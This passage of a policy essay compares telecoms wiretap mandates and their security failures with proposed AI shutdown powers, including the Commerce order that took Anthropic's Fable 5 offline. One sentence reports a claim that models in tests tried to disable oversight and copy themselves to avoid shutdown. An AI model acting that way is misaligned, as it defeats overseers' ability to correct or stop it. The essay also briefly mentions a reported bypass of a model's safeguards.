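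A House investigation in August 2026 raised another possibility. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States after federal efforts to remove them. One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the investigation as bipartisan.

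Chen (2026) reports in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that Chinese experts rejected the accusations as baseless. A network's place on a route shows that traffic could pass through it, but this isn't enough to show that its owner took part or that the hackers first broke in there.

### The FCC's attempt to make carriers secure their networks

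Wyden wrote to the FCC and the Justice Department soon after the first reports, blaming the carriers for poor security and the government for requiring the wiretap systems. He reminded them that FBI director Louis Freeh had told Congress in the 1990s that fears about the security of such systems were "unfounded and misplaced". He asked the FCC to set minimum standards, backed by large fines, yearly independent audits and certificates signed by senior executives. Techdirt's *Wyden: CALEA Hack Proves Dangers Of Government-Mandated Backdoors* reproduces parts of the letter.

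The FCC chose a faster route by reinterpreting the existing law. Section 105 of CALEA, the rule on who can activate a wiretap, covers any interception "effected within" a carrier's "switching premises". The FCC's ruling *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), adopted in January 2025, five days before a change of administration, interpreted this rule much more broadly.

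The commission reasoned that if a carrier must ensure that only authorised interception takes place, it must also keep out everyone without authority, including foreign hackers. The commission concluded that the carrier must secure its whole network, because a hacker can reach a well-protected switch from a poorly protected office computer.

The ruling took effect immediately. It told carriers that they were unlikely to meet their duty without basic precautions such as:

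- limiting what each employee can access
- changing default passwords and requiring strong ones
- asking for more than a password at login
- fixing known flaws

The commission also proposed rules that would have required many other companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to maintain cybersecurity plans. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chair, called the existing rules "not modern", according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024).

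Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC urged the commission to keep it. On 20 November 2025, the commission withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, was now the chair.

#### Three legal objections

The order's simplest objection to the January ruling is that it applied Section 105 to the entire company, while the section mentions a carrier's switching premises. This is a strong argument, because the ruling gave the words "switching premises" almost no effect.

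Another objection is that several appeals courts have held that "interception" in federal wiretap law means capturing a communication during transmission, so reading stored data doesn't count. According to the order, one appeals court has expressed doubt about this limit. If the limit holds, section 105 may not cover much of what the FBI and CISA reported stolen, since call records and information about past court orders are stored data.

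The FCC also decided that it could not enforce its own reading of CALEA without first adopting rules through public comment. Only a court could enforce the Act directly. The FCC had skipped public comment in January, and the rules it proposed at the same time never reached the comment stage.

The withdrawal left CALEA's older security duties in place, such as keeping a record of each tap and filing a security plan with the FCC.

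#### Cooperation or obligation?

The commission also objected on practical grounds that the ruling was vague and treated all carriers alike, whatever their size or risk. It preferred to cooperate with carriers, which had agreed to fix flaws faster, tighten access, search harder for intruders and share more information. Carr said he had been warned that regulation at that moment would discourage companies from cooperating.

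Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She supported cooperation but thought that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers. The order listed other cybersecurity duties that carriers already had, such as those under securities law and state law, but Gomez pointed out that none of them had dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited.

Gomez has the stronger argument on this point. The order criticises the January ruling for not addressing the real threat, but it also says that the hackers relied on publicly known flaws and avoidable weaknesses, and fixing known flaws was one of the precautions the ruling required. The order's evidence that carriers have improved comes largely from a letter by their own trade associations, and the order gives outsiders no standard for checking what any one carrier has done.

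The commission's legal argument could still be right. If so, Congress required every carrier to have a wiretap capability but did not clearly require carriers to secure the network around it.

### The FBI's own copy

A wiretap or pen register order produces a second collection of sensitive data at the agency that requested the order. Section 105 does not cover how the agency should protect that data.

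On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its surveillance networks. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the 'Sophisticated' Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identifies it as the Digital Collection System Network. The network is unclassified and holds data that the bureau obtains through legal orders, including pen register records of whom people contacted.

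The Justice Department told Congress in early March that the intruders had used the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor to get around the FBI's security controls. On 23 March, senior officials classified the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for breaches that are likely to harm national security or other American interests, or that expose a large amount of personal information. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes both notices. The cause and culprit are not fully public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

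Two people familiar with the matter said the breach exposed phone numbers, probably including those of people the FBI was monitoring. A number does not always identify its user, but a foreign intelligence service would recognise the numbers of its own agents. John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime official, said the service could learn from the numbers whom "they need to cut ties with".

The intruders did not need the content of any conversation to learn who was under investigation. A law that limited an agency to metadata would protect that content, but a thief could still identify the agency's targets. Better security at the carriers would not have helped either, because the FBI already had its own copy of the data.

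This breach, like Salt Typhoon, is only indirect evidence about mandates. Police would hold some surveillance records even if no law required carriers to build in a wiretap capability. But a capability that makes surveillance quicker and easier is likely to produce more of those records.

A separate theft in September 2026 is less relevant here because the data came from personnel records, not a surveillance system. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen personal data on thousands of FBI employees, and the bureau said it was investigating. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the exposed employees include analysts who work on electronic surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use their names to choose whom to bribe or threaten. In 2006, ETSI warned carriers about this danger from insiders.

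### Would an AI company's watch list be worth stealing?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has ten accounts with an AI developer and uses them to help write hacking tools. A court orders the developer to monitor two of them. If the service's hackers copy the list of monitored accounts, the service learns that those two are being monitored and the other eight apparently aren't. It can then abandon the two, or keep using them to mislead investigators.

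A list of monitored AI accounts would be a target for the same reason as a carrier's list of wiretaps. It might reveal less, because police tap phones in many kinds of cases and have had less time to find uses for monitoring AI accounts. But a few developers serve very many people, so one theft could expose investigations by many agencies.

The stored conversations could be worth more than the list, because a developer's records go back as far as the company has kept them, while a wiretap captures only calls made after someone starts it. The FBI's advice on encryption does little to protect these conversations, since the developer is usually one of the parties to them.

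A shutdown control contains almost no secrets, so a spy would gain little from it, but it would interest an attacker who wants to cause disruption. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies believe another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, has been preparing to disrupt infrastructure rather than to spy on it. A group like that might gain access to a shutdown control and not use it until a crisis. An audit log that recorded only shutdowns would not reveal the intrusion before then, so the company would also need to log every login and every change to who has access.

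Developers that run their own services can already stop their models, so a mandate would add risk mainly by giving outsiders a new way to send commands or by making every company's shutdown control work the same way.

#### Who would have to protect it?

American law currently spreads these duties unevenly:

| Target | What an intruder could gain | Who must protect it |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier's wiretap system | Names of targets, possibly their calls | The carrier, under CALEA, within disputed limits |
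| An agency's surveillance records | Targets' numbers and contacts | The agency and its contractors, under federal information-security law |
| An AI developer's stored conversations | Past prompts and answers | The developer, under state laws on customer data where they apply |
| An AI developer's list of monitored accounts | Which accounts investigators are watching | The developer, but perhaps only under general laws |
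| An AI shutdown control | The power to interrupt a service | The operator, but with no duty specific to the control |

CALEA's security duty applies to telecommunications carriers, so a new law requiring an AI developer to monitor accounts would not by itself bring the developer under that duty. Some of the general laws that the FCC listed in 2025 could help. Several states require businesses to take reasonable care of customers' data. That requirement fits stored conversations well but fits a shutdown control poorly, because the control isn't information about a customer. Publicly traded companies must also disclose serious cybersecurity incidents to investors, but they do so after the damage has occurred.

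The AI Kill Switch Act would not close this gap. If CISA ran a system for sending shutdown orders, federal information-security law would require the agency to protect its end. Security at the company's end would depend on whatever rules CISA was able to write.

The dispute over section 105 suggests that a security duty for AI developers would work better if it named the shutdown control, the stored data, the list of monitored accounts and any network that gives access to them. Otherwise, a duty to secure "the shutdown control" might not cover the office computers through which a hacker could reach it, and a ban on unauthorised "interception" might not cover stored conversations. Legislators would also need to say which regulator can enforce the duty and whether it must write rules before doing so.

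None of this would protect the copies an agency keeps. The agency could reduce that risk by leaving the records with the developer, requesting only what a court order allows, and deleting the results when it no longer needs them for the case. The developer would then know more about the investigation, and its own records would become a more attractive target.

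## Do these powers stay within their first limits?

Civil-liberties groups expect a built-in capability to expand beyond the purpose a legislature approved. This has happened often enough in telecoms law to take the concern seriously, although some limits have lasted for decades and some of the expansion was easy to defend.

A power can expand to more companies, more kinds of data or new purposes. If people move their calls from telephone lines to the internet and a wiretap law is extended to cover those calls, police can hear much the same conversations as before. But if an agency traces people who share films using records that companies kept for terrorism cases, customers face surveillance that nobody debated when the law passed.

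### Wiretaps follow callers onto the internet

As passed in 1994, CALEA covered telephone carriers and exempted information services. According to CDT's *CALEA Background* (2010), the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC in March 2004 to extend the law to broadband and internet telephony (voice calls over broadband), and the FCC agreed in August 2005.

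The FCC extended the wiretap requirements to internet telephony and broadband under a clause that lets it treat the provider of a replacement for local telephone service as a telephone carrier. Internet telephony easily qualified. The argument for broadband was weaker because it relied on broadband having replaced dial-up internet access over telephone lines.

The exemption was a bigger obstacle. In 2002 the FCC had classified cable broadband as an information service under another communications law, which defined that term almost identically, and the Supreme Court had upheld that decision. The FCC now pointed out that CALEA exempts a company only "insofar as" it provides information services, so a broadband company could be partly covered. It had to make the traffic it carried available for wiretaps, but not the e-mail it stored or the websites it hosted.

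Universities, civil-liberties groups and technology companies challenged the decision, and on 9 June 2006 two of three appeals judges sided with the FCC. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, Sentelle (2006) reasoned that Congress had left the FCC to decide which new services counted. The law at the time also required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if another reading was better.

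Judge Harry Edwards dissented and called the FCC's reasoning on broadband "utter gobbledygook". CALEA exempts information services, which it defines as services offered "via telecommunications". Edwards argued that if the FCC could always split off the telecommunications part and regulate it, the exemption would cover nothing. He argued that an agency that wanted more authority should ask Congress for it.

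Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, complained that Congress had designed the law for the phone network of its day and that the ruling stretched it to fit "the Internet of 2006", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. FCC commissioner Deborah Tate had said the agency was "not expanding the reach of the statute", RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC* reports.

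Even Edwards accepted that internet telephony replaced ordinary phone service and that the FCC could have covered it. A wiretap law that a suspect could escape by changing phone company would be hard to defend. Police also still needed the same court orders after the extension. The newly covered companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, and the FCC ruled out reimbursing carriers for the work.

A regulator would find this harder today. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the general rule that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency now has to persuade judges that its reading is the best one. But Congress can still expressly give a decision to an agency, as it would with CISA's yearly updates under the AI Kill Switch Act.

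### Europe's records of everyone's calls

In Europe the legislature itself made the change. Telecoms companies had generally had to delete or anonymise call records once they no longer needed them for purposes such as billing. After the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted its 2006 data retention directive, which required companies to keep metadata on calls, e-mail and internet access, but not content, for between six months and two years. The stated purpose was to investigate serious crime, which each country could define for itself.

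The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* in April 2014, eight years after it took effect. The judges accepted the aim of fighting serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access to the data.

The ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws that countries had passed to carry out the directive. Britain's Parliament rushed through a replacement in July 2014, with an expiry date at the end of 2016. The deadline forced Parliament to debate the subject again, and it then passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which is broader. An expiry date can therefore make lawmakers reconsider a power, but they may still expand it.

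Retained data is now also used for less serious offences. In 2024 the same European court allowed France, under strict conditions, to use internet addresses kept by providers to identify people suspected of sharing copyrighted works. This is about the clearest example in the telecoms record of a power expanding beyond its original purpose. However, the court examined this use in public and limited it mainly to identifying the person behind an address.

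### A secret notice to Apple

The 2016 British law lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. A senior judge serving as a judicial commissioner has to approve the notice. The company generally can't tell anyone about it.

Apple received a British government notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a customer's iCloud storage on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the files or hand them over. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025. About 40 million people there use iCloud, according to Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group challenging the law.

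The original notice would have given access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The American government objected, and in August 2025 its intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* then reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, aimed at British users. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* reports that Apple's first legal challenge ended soon afterwards because of a "change in circumstances".

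Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026. The Home Office still argued that confirming the notice would damage national security. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three tribunal judges hearing the case, rejected that argument on 19 November. According to Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, they held that anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice. The judges also inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press about it.

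The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

The government denies that it is expanding its powers. A spokesperson said that Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That description is fair when measured against what police could obtain before Apple introduced the feature. It is less convincing for the first notice, if that notice did cover customers worldwide.

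Outsiders had no good way to judge the notice. In February 2026 the British information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to say whether it held any information about it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Two American legislators complained that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General but barred the company from giving Congress further details. Judging by press reports, American diplomatic pressure did more to narrow the notice than any safeguard in British law.

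### Canada's second attempt

Canada has been debating similar powers. Its government put them in a border-security bill, C-2, in June 2025, met strong opposition, and introduced a separate bill, C-22, on 12 March 2026. Supporters say police sometimes get a court order and then find that the provider never built the means to comply. One supporter said in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca that investigations had stalled or gone cold for this reason alone.

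The bill would let the cabinet impose duties on "core providers", a group to be defined later, and let the public safety minister give orders to other electronic services. Fasken's *Bill C-22* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the SECU Committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), the House of Commons committee's report, and the Senate's votes show how its terms changed:

| Provision | Bill C-2, June 2025 | Bill C-22, March 2026 | House committee, June 2026 | Senate, December 2026 |
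|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata retention | None | Up to one year | Up to six months, for data essential to investigations | Kept |
| Minister's orders to a provider | After consultation | Intelligence Commissioner must approve | Expire within two years | Each duty must be necessary and proportionate |
| Ban on creating a "systemic vulnerability" | Term left to regulations | Term defined in the bill | Excludes risks only to people under a warrant | Definition widened, exclusion kept |

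The power in the first row, metadata retention, grew while the others mostly narrowed. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor and critic of the bill, points out that C-2 did not include metadata retention, yet one senator now calls data retention "the whole purpose of this legislation". *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) also reports that officials opposed limiting retention to data that companies already collect. They want some companies to start keeping data such as the signals between phones and cell towers. The bill does exclude content, web browsing history and social media activity.

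Bill C-22 also distinguishes more carefully between what police could demand with and without a judge's order. Without an order, they could ask only a telecoms company, and only whether it serves a particular person or account. An order would let them get a subscriber's details from anyone who provides services to the public. Justice officials confirmed that this could include a daycare centre, according to *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (Geist, 2026).

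The House committee added an encryption clause modelled on CALEA's to the Canadian bill. Geist (2026) explains in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the bill applies this limit to messaging services, which CALEA exempts altogether. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has said it would leave Canada rather than weaken its product.

On 3 December senators rejected, by 49 votes to 13, a stronger ban on making providers weaken their encryption. One opponent argued that the ban would erode the bill and was also unnecessary, because the bill doesn't touch end-to-end encryption. The exclusion for people under a warrant leaves some doubt about that. For example, it might permit an order to secretly add police to one suspect's group chat, as Levy and Robinson proposed in Britain.

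The Senate passed the bill the same day by 58 votes to 6, and the House of Commons must now consider the Senate's changes. The government opposed the "necessary and proportionate" test, so that limit may not survive. The process was far more open than the British one, but the government cut short the House debate in June, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*.

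### The chats OpenAI couldn't delete

The best-known order to keep AI conversations came from a judge in a private lawsuit, the *New York Times* copyright case. On 13 May 2025, the court told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order unprecedented and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. A more senior judge rejected the objection, partly because OpenAI's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons, Dataconomy reports.

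The duty lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI and the news organisations agreed to end it, and the court approved their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) in October. OpenAI could delete new logs again from 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

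The order made one company store more data for one case, and it did not expand further. The publishers also reduced their demand for the contents from 120 million conversations to 20 million, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. This is therefore only weak evidence that a retention duty tends to spread.

It is better evidence that people will want stored conversations for other purposes. The publishers now allege that OpenAI had separately assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations to study copyright infringement for itself. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for deleting logs and hiding its search tools. If they are right about the collection, the publishers now want to use as evidence a dataset that OpenAI built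 for its own use.

Governments had asked for much less, at least at first. OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts in response, according to company figures that *Forbes* reported in October 2025. That is fewer than two accounts per request, so OpenAI was evidently not answering searches of all its users' prompts. The figures are two years old, cover one company, and don't show how the requests have changed since. To show whether requests are being made for new purposes, a published count would have to separate content from metadata and list the kinds of crime involved.

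### From counting chips to judging models

The scope of a power can widen while it is still only a proposal, as happened with the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule for cloud companies. Most rules on computing power apply above a fixed amount of computing, but this one would also have made reporting depend on what a model could do. Lu notes that the draft didn't explain how to judge this. The draft's examples of malicious activity included generating misinformation and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic.

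The extra condition could have required much more intrusive monitoring, even though it spared harmless models, because a cloud company can't tell from its bills what a model is able to do. The department made the proposal openly and never finalised it, so the case provides little evidence about what happens to a rule once it is in force.

### Where the growth happened

| Case | Who decided | Companies covered | Data | Purpose |
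|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA extension, 2005 | Regulator | Broadband and internet telephone companies added | Internet traffic added | Unchanged |
| EU directive, 2006 | Legislature | Telecoms and internet companies across the EU | Records that companies would have deleted | Investigating serious crime |
| Notices to Apple, 2025 | Minister, in secret | One company | Apparently, files that only customers could unlock | No new purpose known |
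| Canada's Bill C-22 | Legislature, with details left to ministers | Messaging and other online services | Metadata that some companies don't collect | Existing kinds of investigation |
| OpenAI order, 2025 | Judge | One company | Conversations that users had deleted | Evidence in a copyright case |
| Cloud proposal, 2024 | Regulator, never final | American cloud companies | Judgements about models' abilities | Preventing cyberattacks |

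Examples of these powers being extended to more companies and data are much easier to find here than examples of their being used for new purposes. This may be partly because adding companies to a mandate usually takes a rule or a bill, while police can put existing records to a new use one court order at a time, as they did with reverse warrants for Google's location data.

### Why some limits held

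One of CALEA's limits has held and another gave way. Its encryption clause has survived since 1994, although the FBI has repeatedly asked for access to encrypted data. That clause depends on whether the carrier supplied the encryption and whether it has the information needed to undo it. The clause on new services depends instead on the FCC's judgment of the public interest, and the law expanded through this more open-ended clause.

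The wording is probably not the whole explanation, since technology companies and security researchers fought hard for encryption and Congress could have changed the clause at any time. But changing the clause required winning a vote in Congress, while extending wiretaps to broadband required persuading a regulator and then two judges.

Courts have a mixed record of limiting these powers. They struck down the European directive after eight years, but they upheld the FCC's extension of CALEA. In Britain, they have so far confirmed that the notice exists, nearly two years after the first press reports. Courts can do more when they review each use in advance, as with wiretap orders under CALEA, than when they hear a challenge to a system already running.

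Expiry dates and published counts are harder to assess. Canada's two-year limit would make the minister justify each order again, but nobody has tested it. A Senate committee also voted 7 to 6 for an annual report on orders for subscriber information. Such reports can't stop these powers from expanding by themselves, but similar reports in Britain would have given legislators something to question long before a tribunal confirmed the notice to Apple.

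Closed definitions can become outdated as technology changes. If no regulator could have updated CALEA, it would have missed internet telephony until Congress acted. An AI law could let an agency adjust a number, such as the amount of computing that triggers a report, but require a new legislative vote before anyone collects another kind of data or uses data for another purpose.

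## Is an order to stop a service different from an order to listen?

A phone call continues while police tap it, but when an official orders an AI developer to withdraw a model, all its users lose access, including people who aren't suspected of anything. The comparison between wiretaps and AI is weakest for shutdown orders, because they can go wrong in different ways and need different safeguards.

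### Lost secrets and lost service

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, and availability, which means keeping a system working for the people who need it. A misused wiretap damages confidentiality, while a misused shutdown damages availability.

People notice a service shutdown much sooner than secret listening. The Athens intruders listened for months before undelivered text messages led to their discovery. When Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model on 12 June 2026 to comply with a government order, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script received a normal reply at 9:57pm Eastern time and an error message at 9:59pm.

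A company can reverse a shutdown by turning the model back on, but nobody can take back a conversation that a spy has copied. Some harm from a shutdown may still be permanent, for example if a hospital loses a system during an emergency. A wiretap exposes its targets and the people they talk to, while a shutdown affects everyone who relies on the model and can't quickly replace it.

Customers can prepare for a shutdown by testing a second model in advance. The error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that was still running. A business that had already tested its software with Opus 4.8 could have switched that night.

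### Would the switch itself be the danger?

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* acknowledges that the Clipper Chip put confidentiality at risk, while a kill switch puts availability at risk. It argues that Congress would still be making the same mistake by deliberately adding a point of failure to technology that people depend on. The main danger it describes is that one control could disrupt many banks, online shops, power grids and water systems, because they are starting to use AI agents.

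The commentary also calls a company's revenue and computing power poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. It instead recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. It recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finish its security standards for agents first.

The Washington Examiner article opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air and is trying to take down the electricity grid. If a kill switch ever caused a disaster like that, as the headline predicts, it would most plausibly be because someone attacked the switch. If air traffic control relied on one model, an attacker who could shut down that model could disable air traffic control without breaking into it.

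That danger is real, but it comes mostly from thousands of organisations relying on the same model. A software bug or a power failure could also stop the model, whether or not Congress passes the bill. A mandate that opened a new route for outside commands would add to the risk, but one that also required companies to provide a backup could reduce it.

The bill's supporters made their arguments when Lieu and Moran introduced it, before the Examiner article appeared, but some of those arguments answer these objections. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. If a model might do that outside a test, an unreliable shutdown switch is also a point of failure. Lieu's office also stressed that officials could start by slowing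 a system down instead of shutting it down fully.

Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that the idea is popular, but voters don't know whether engineers could secure the switch. Customers' behaviour is more informative, and TechTarget reports that some companies already ask for similar controls in their contracts with AI vendors. These companies evidently think being able to stop an agent protects them, at least when they have a say in using the control.

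### More than 18 days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21pm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

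Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what followed. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, claimed the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

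Anthropic said the method had turned up only minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Amazon report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that result, but the government had not published its own evaluation for outsiders to compare with it.

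On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time". Fable stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models.

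By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to some future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

Some of these commitments continued existing work, so it isn't clear how many resulted from the order. But a shutdown gives officials bargaining power that a wiretap doesn't. A carrier loses little while a tap runs, whereas a developer loses business every day its model is offline and may agree to things that no law requires to get it back.

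### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect without the public comment normally needed for a new rule. Rozenshtein notes that the department had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

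Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order nevertheless applied to foreigners everywhere, including, for example, accountants in Canada. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

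It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Lawyers have considered three possibilities:

- **The trained parameters.** Rozenshtein thinks these fit export law best. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the parameters alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous answers.** An answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.
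- **Use of the model.** This is the only reading that supports the whole order, and it is the hardest to defend. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought the Commerce Department didn't yet have that power.

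The government could reply that using a model can give away the technology behind it. In "distillation", for example, a rival developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review says the comparison with ordinary software does not help the government. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

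No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). A shutdown can therefore cause harm and end before a judge rules on whether it was lawful, which leaves officials free to rely on the same reading of the law again.

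### A power without standards

Rozenshtein accepted that the government had a plausible legal basis, but he objected that it had acted through a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. He argued that if the government wants to switch powerful models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the government should be able to block models that outside assessments showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Concern about favouritism was hard to dismiss in June, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order. Published criteria would have helped the government show that it was treating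 Anthropic like any other developer.

Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other available models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. One of them, Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

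At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so an ordinary application can get wider scrutiny than this order, which took two models offline worldwide.

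Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, and he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about speed, since writing a public rule can take months and the government may have less time than that to stop a dangerous model. But Congress could write the criteria for emergencies beforehand, as Rozenshtein proposed.

Officials can also limit a model without an order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. A company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal. It may also feel little freedom to refuse. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

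### Older powers to close a network

CALEA is about listening, but American telecoms law and practice also include ways to shut a network down.

#### The president's emergency powers

A section of the U.S. Code dating from 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. Closing wire communication facilities requires a war or the threat of one. The power over wire facilities ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner. The power over radio has no such deadline. Mobile phones communicate by radio, so the looser rule might apply to mobile networks.

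The government must pay fair compensation if it takes over a station or network, but the law doesn't clearly require payment if the government only closes one.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces these powers to a 1912 radio law and calls them "little used and largely forgotten". JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticises them as unchecked. But they require the president to issue a proclamation before closing anything. That safeguard was missing in June 2026, when Lutnick acted through a private letter. Anthropic announced the order the same day, but the letter became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later.

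#### The secret protocol for mobile phones

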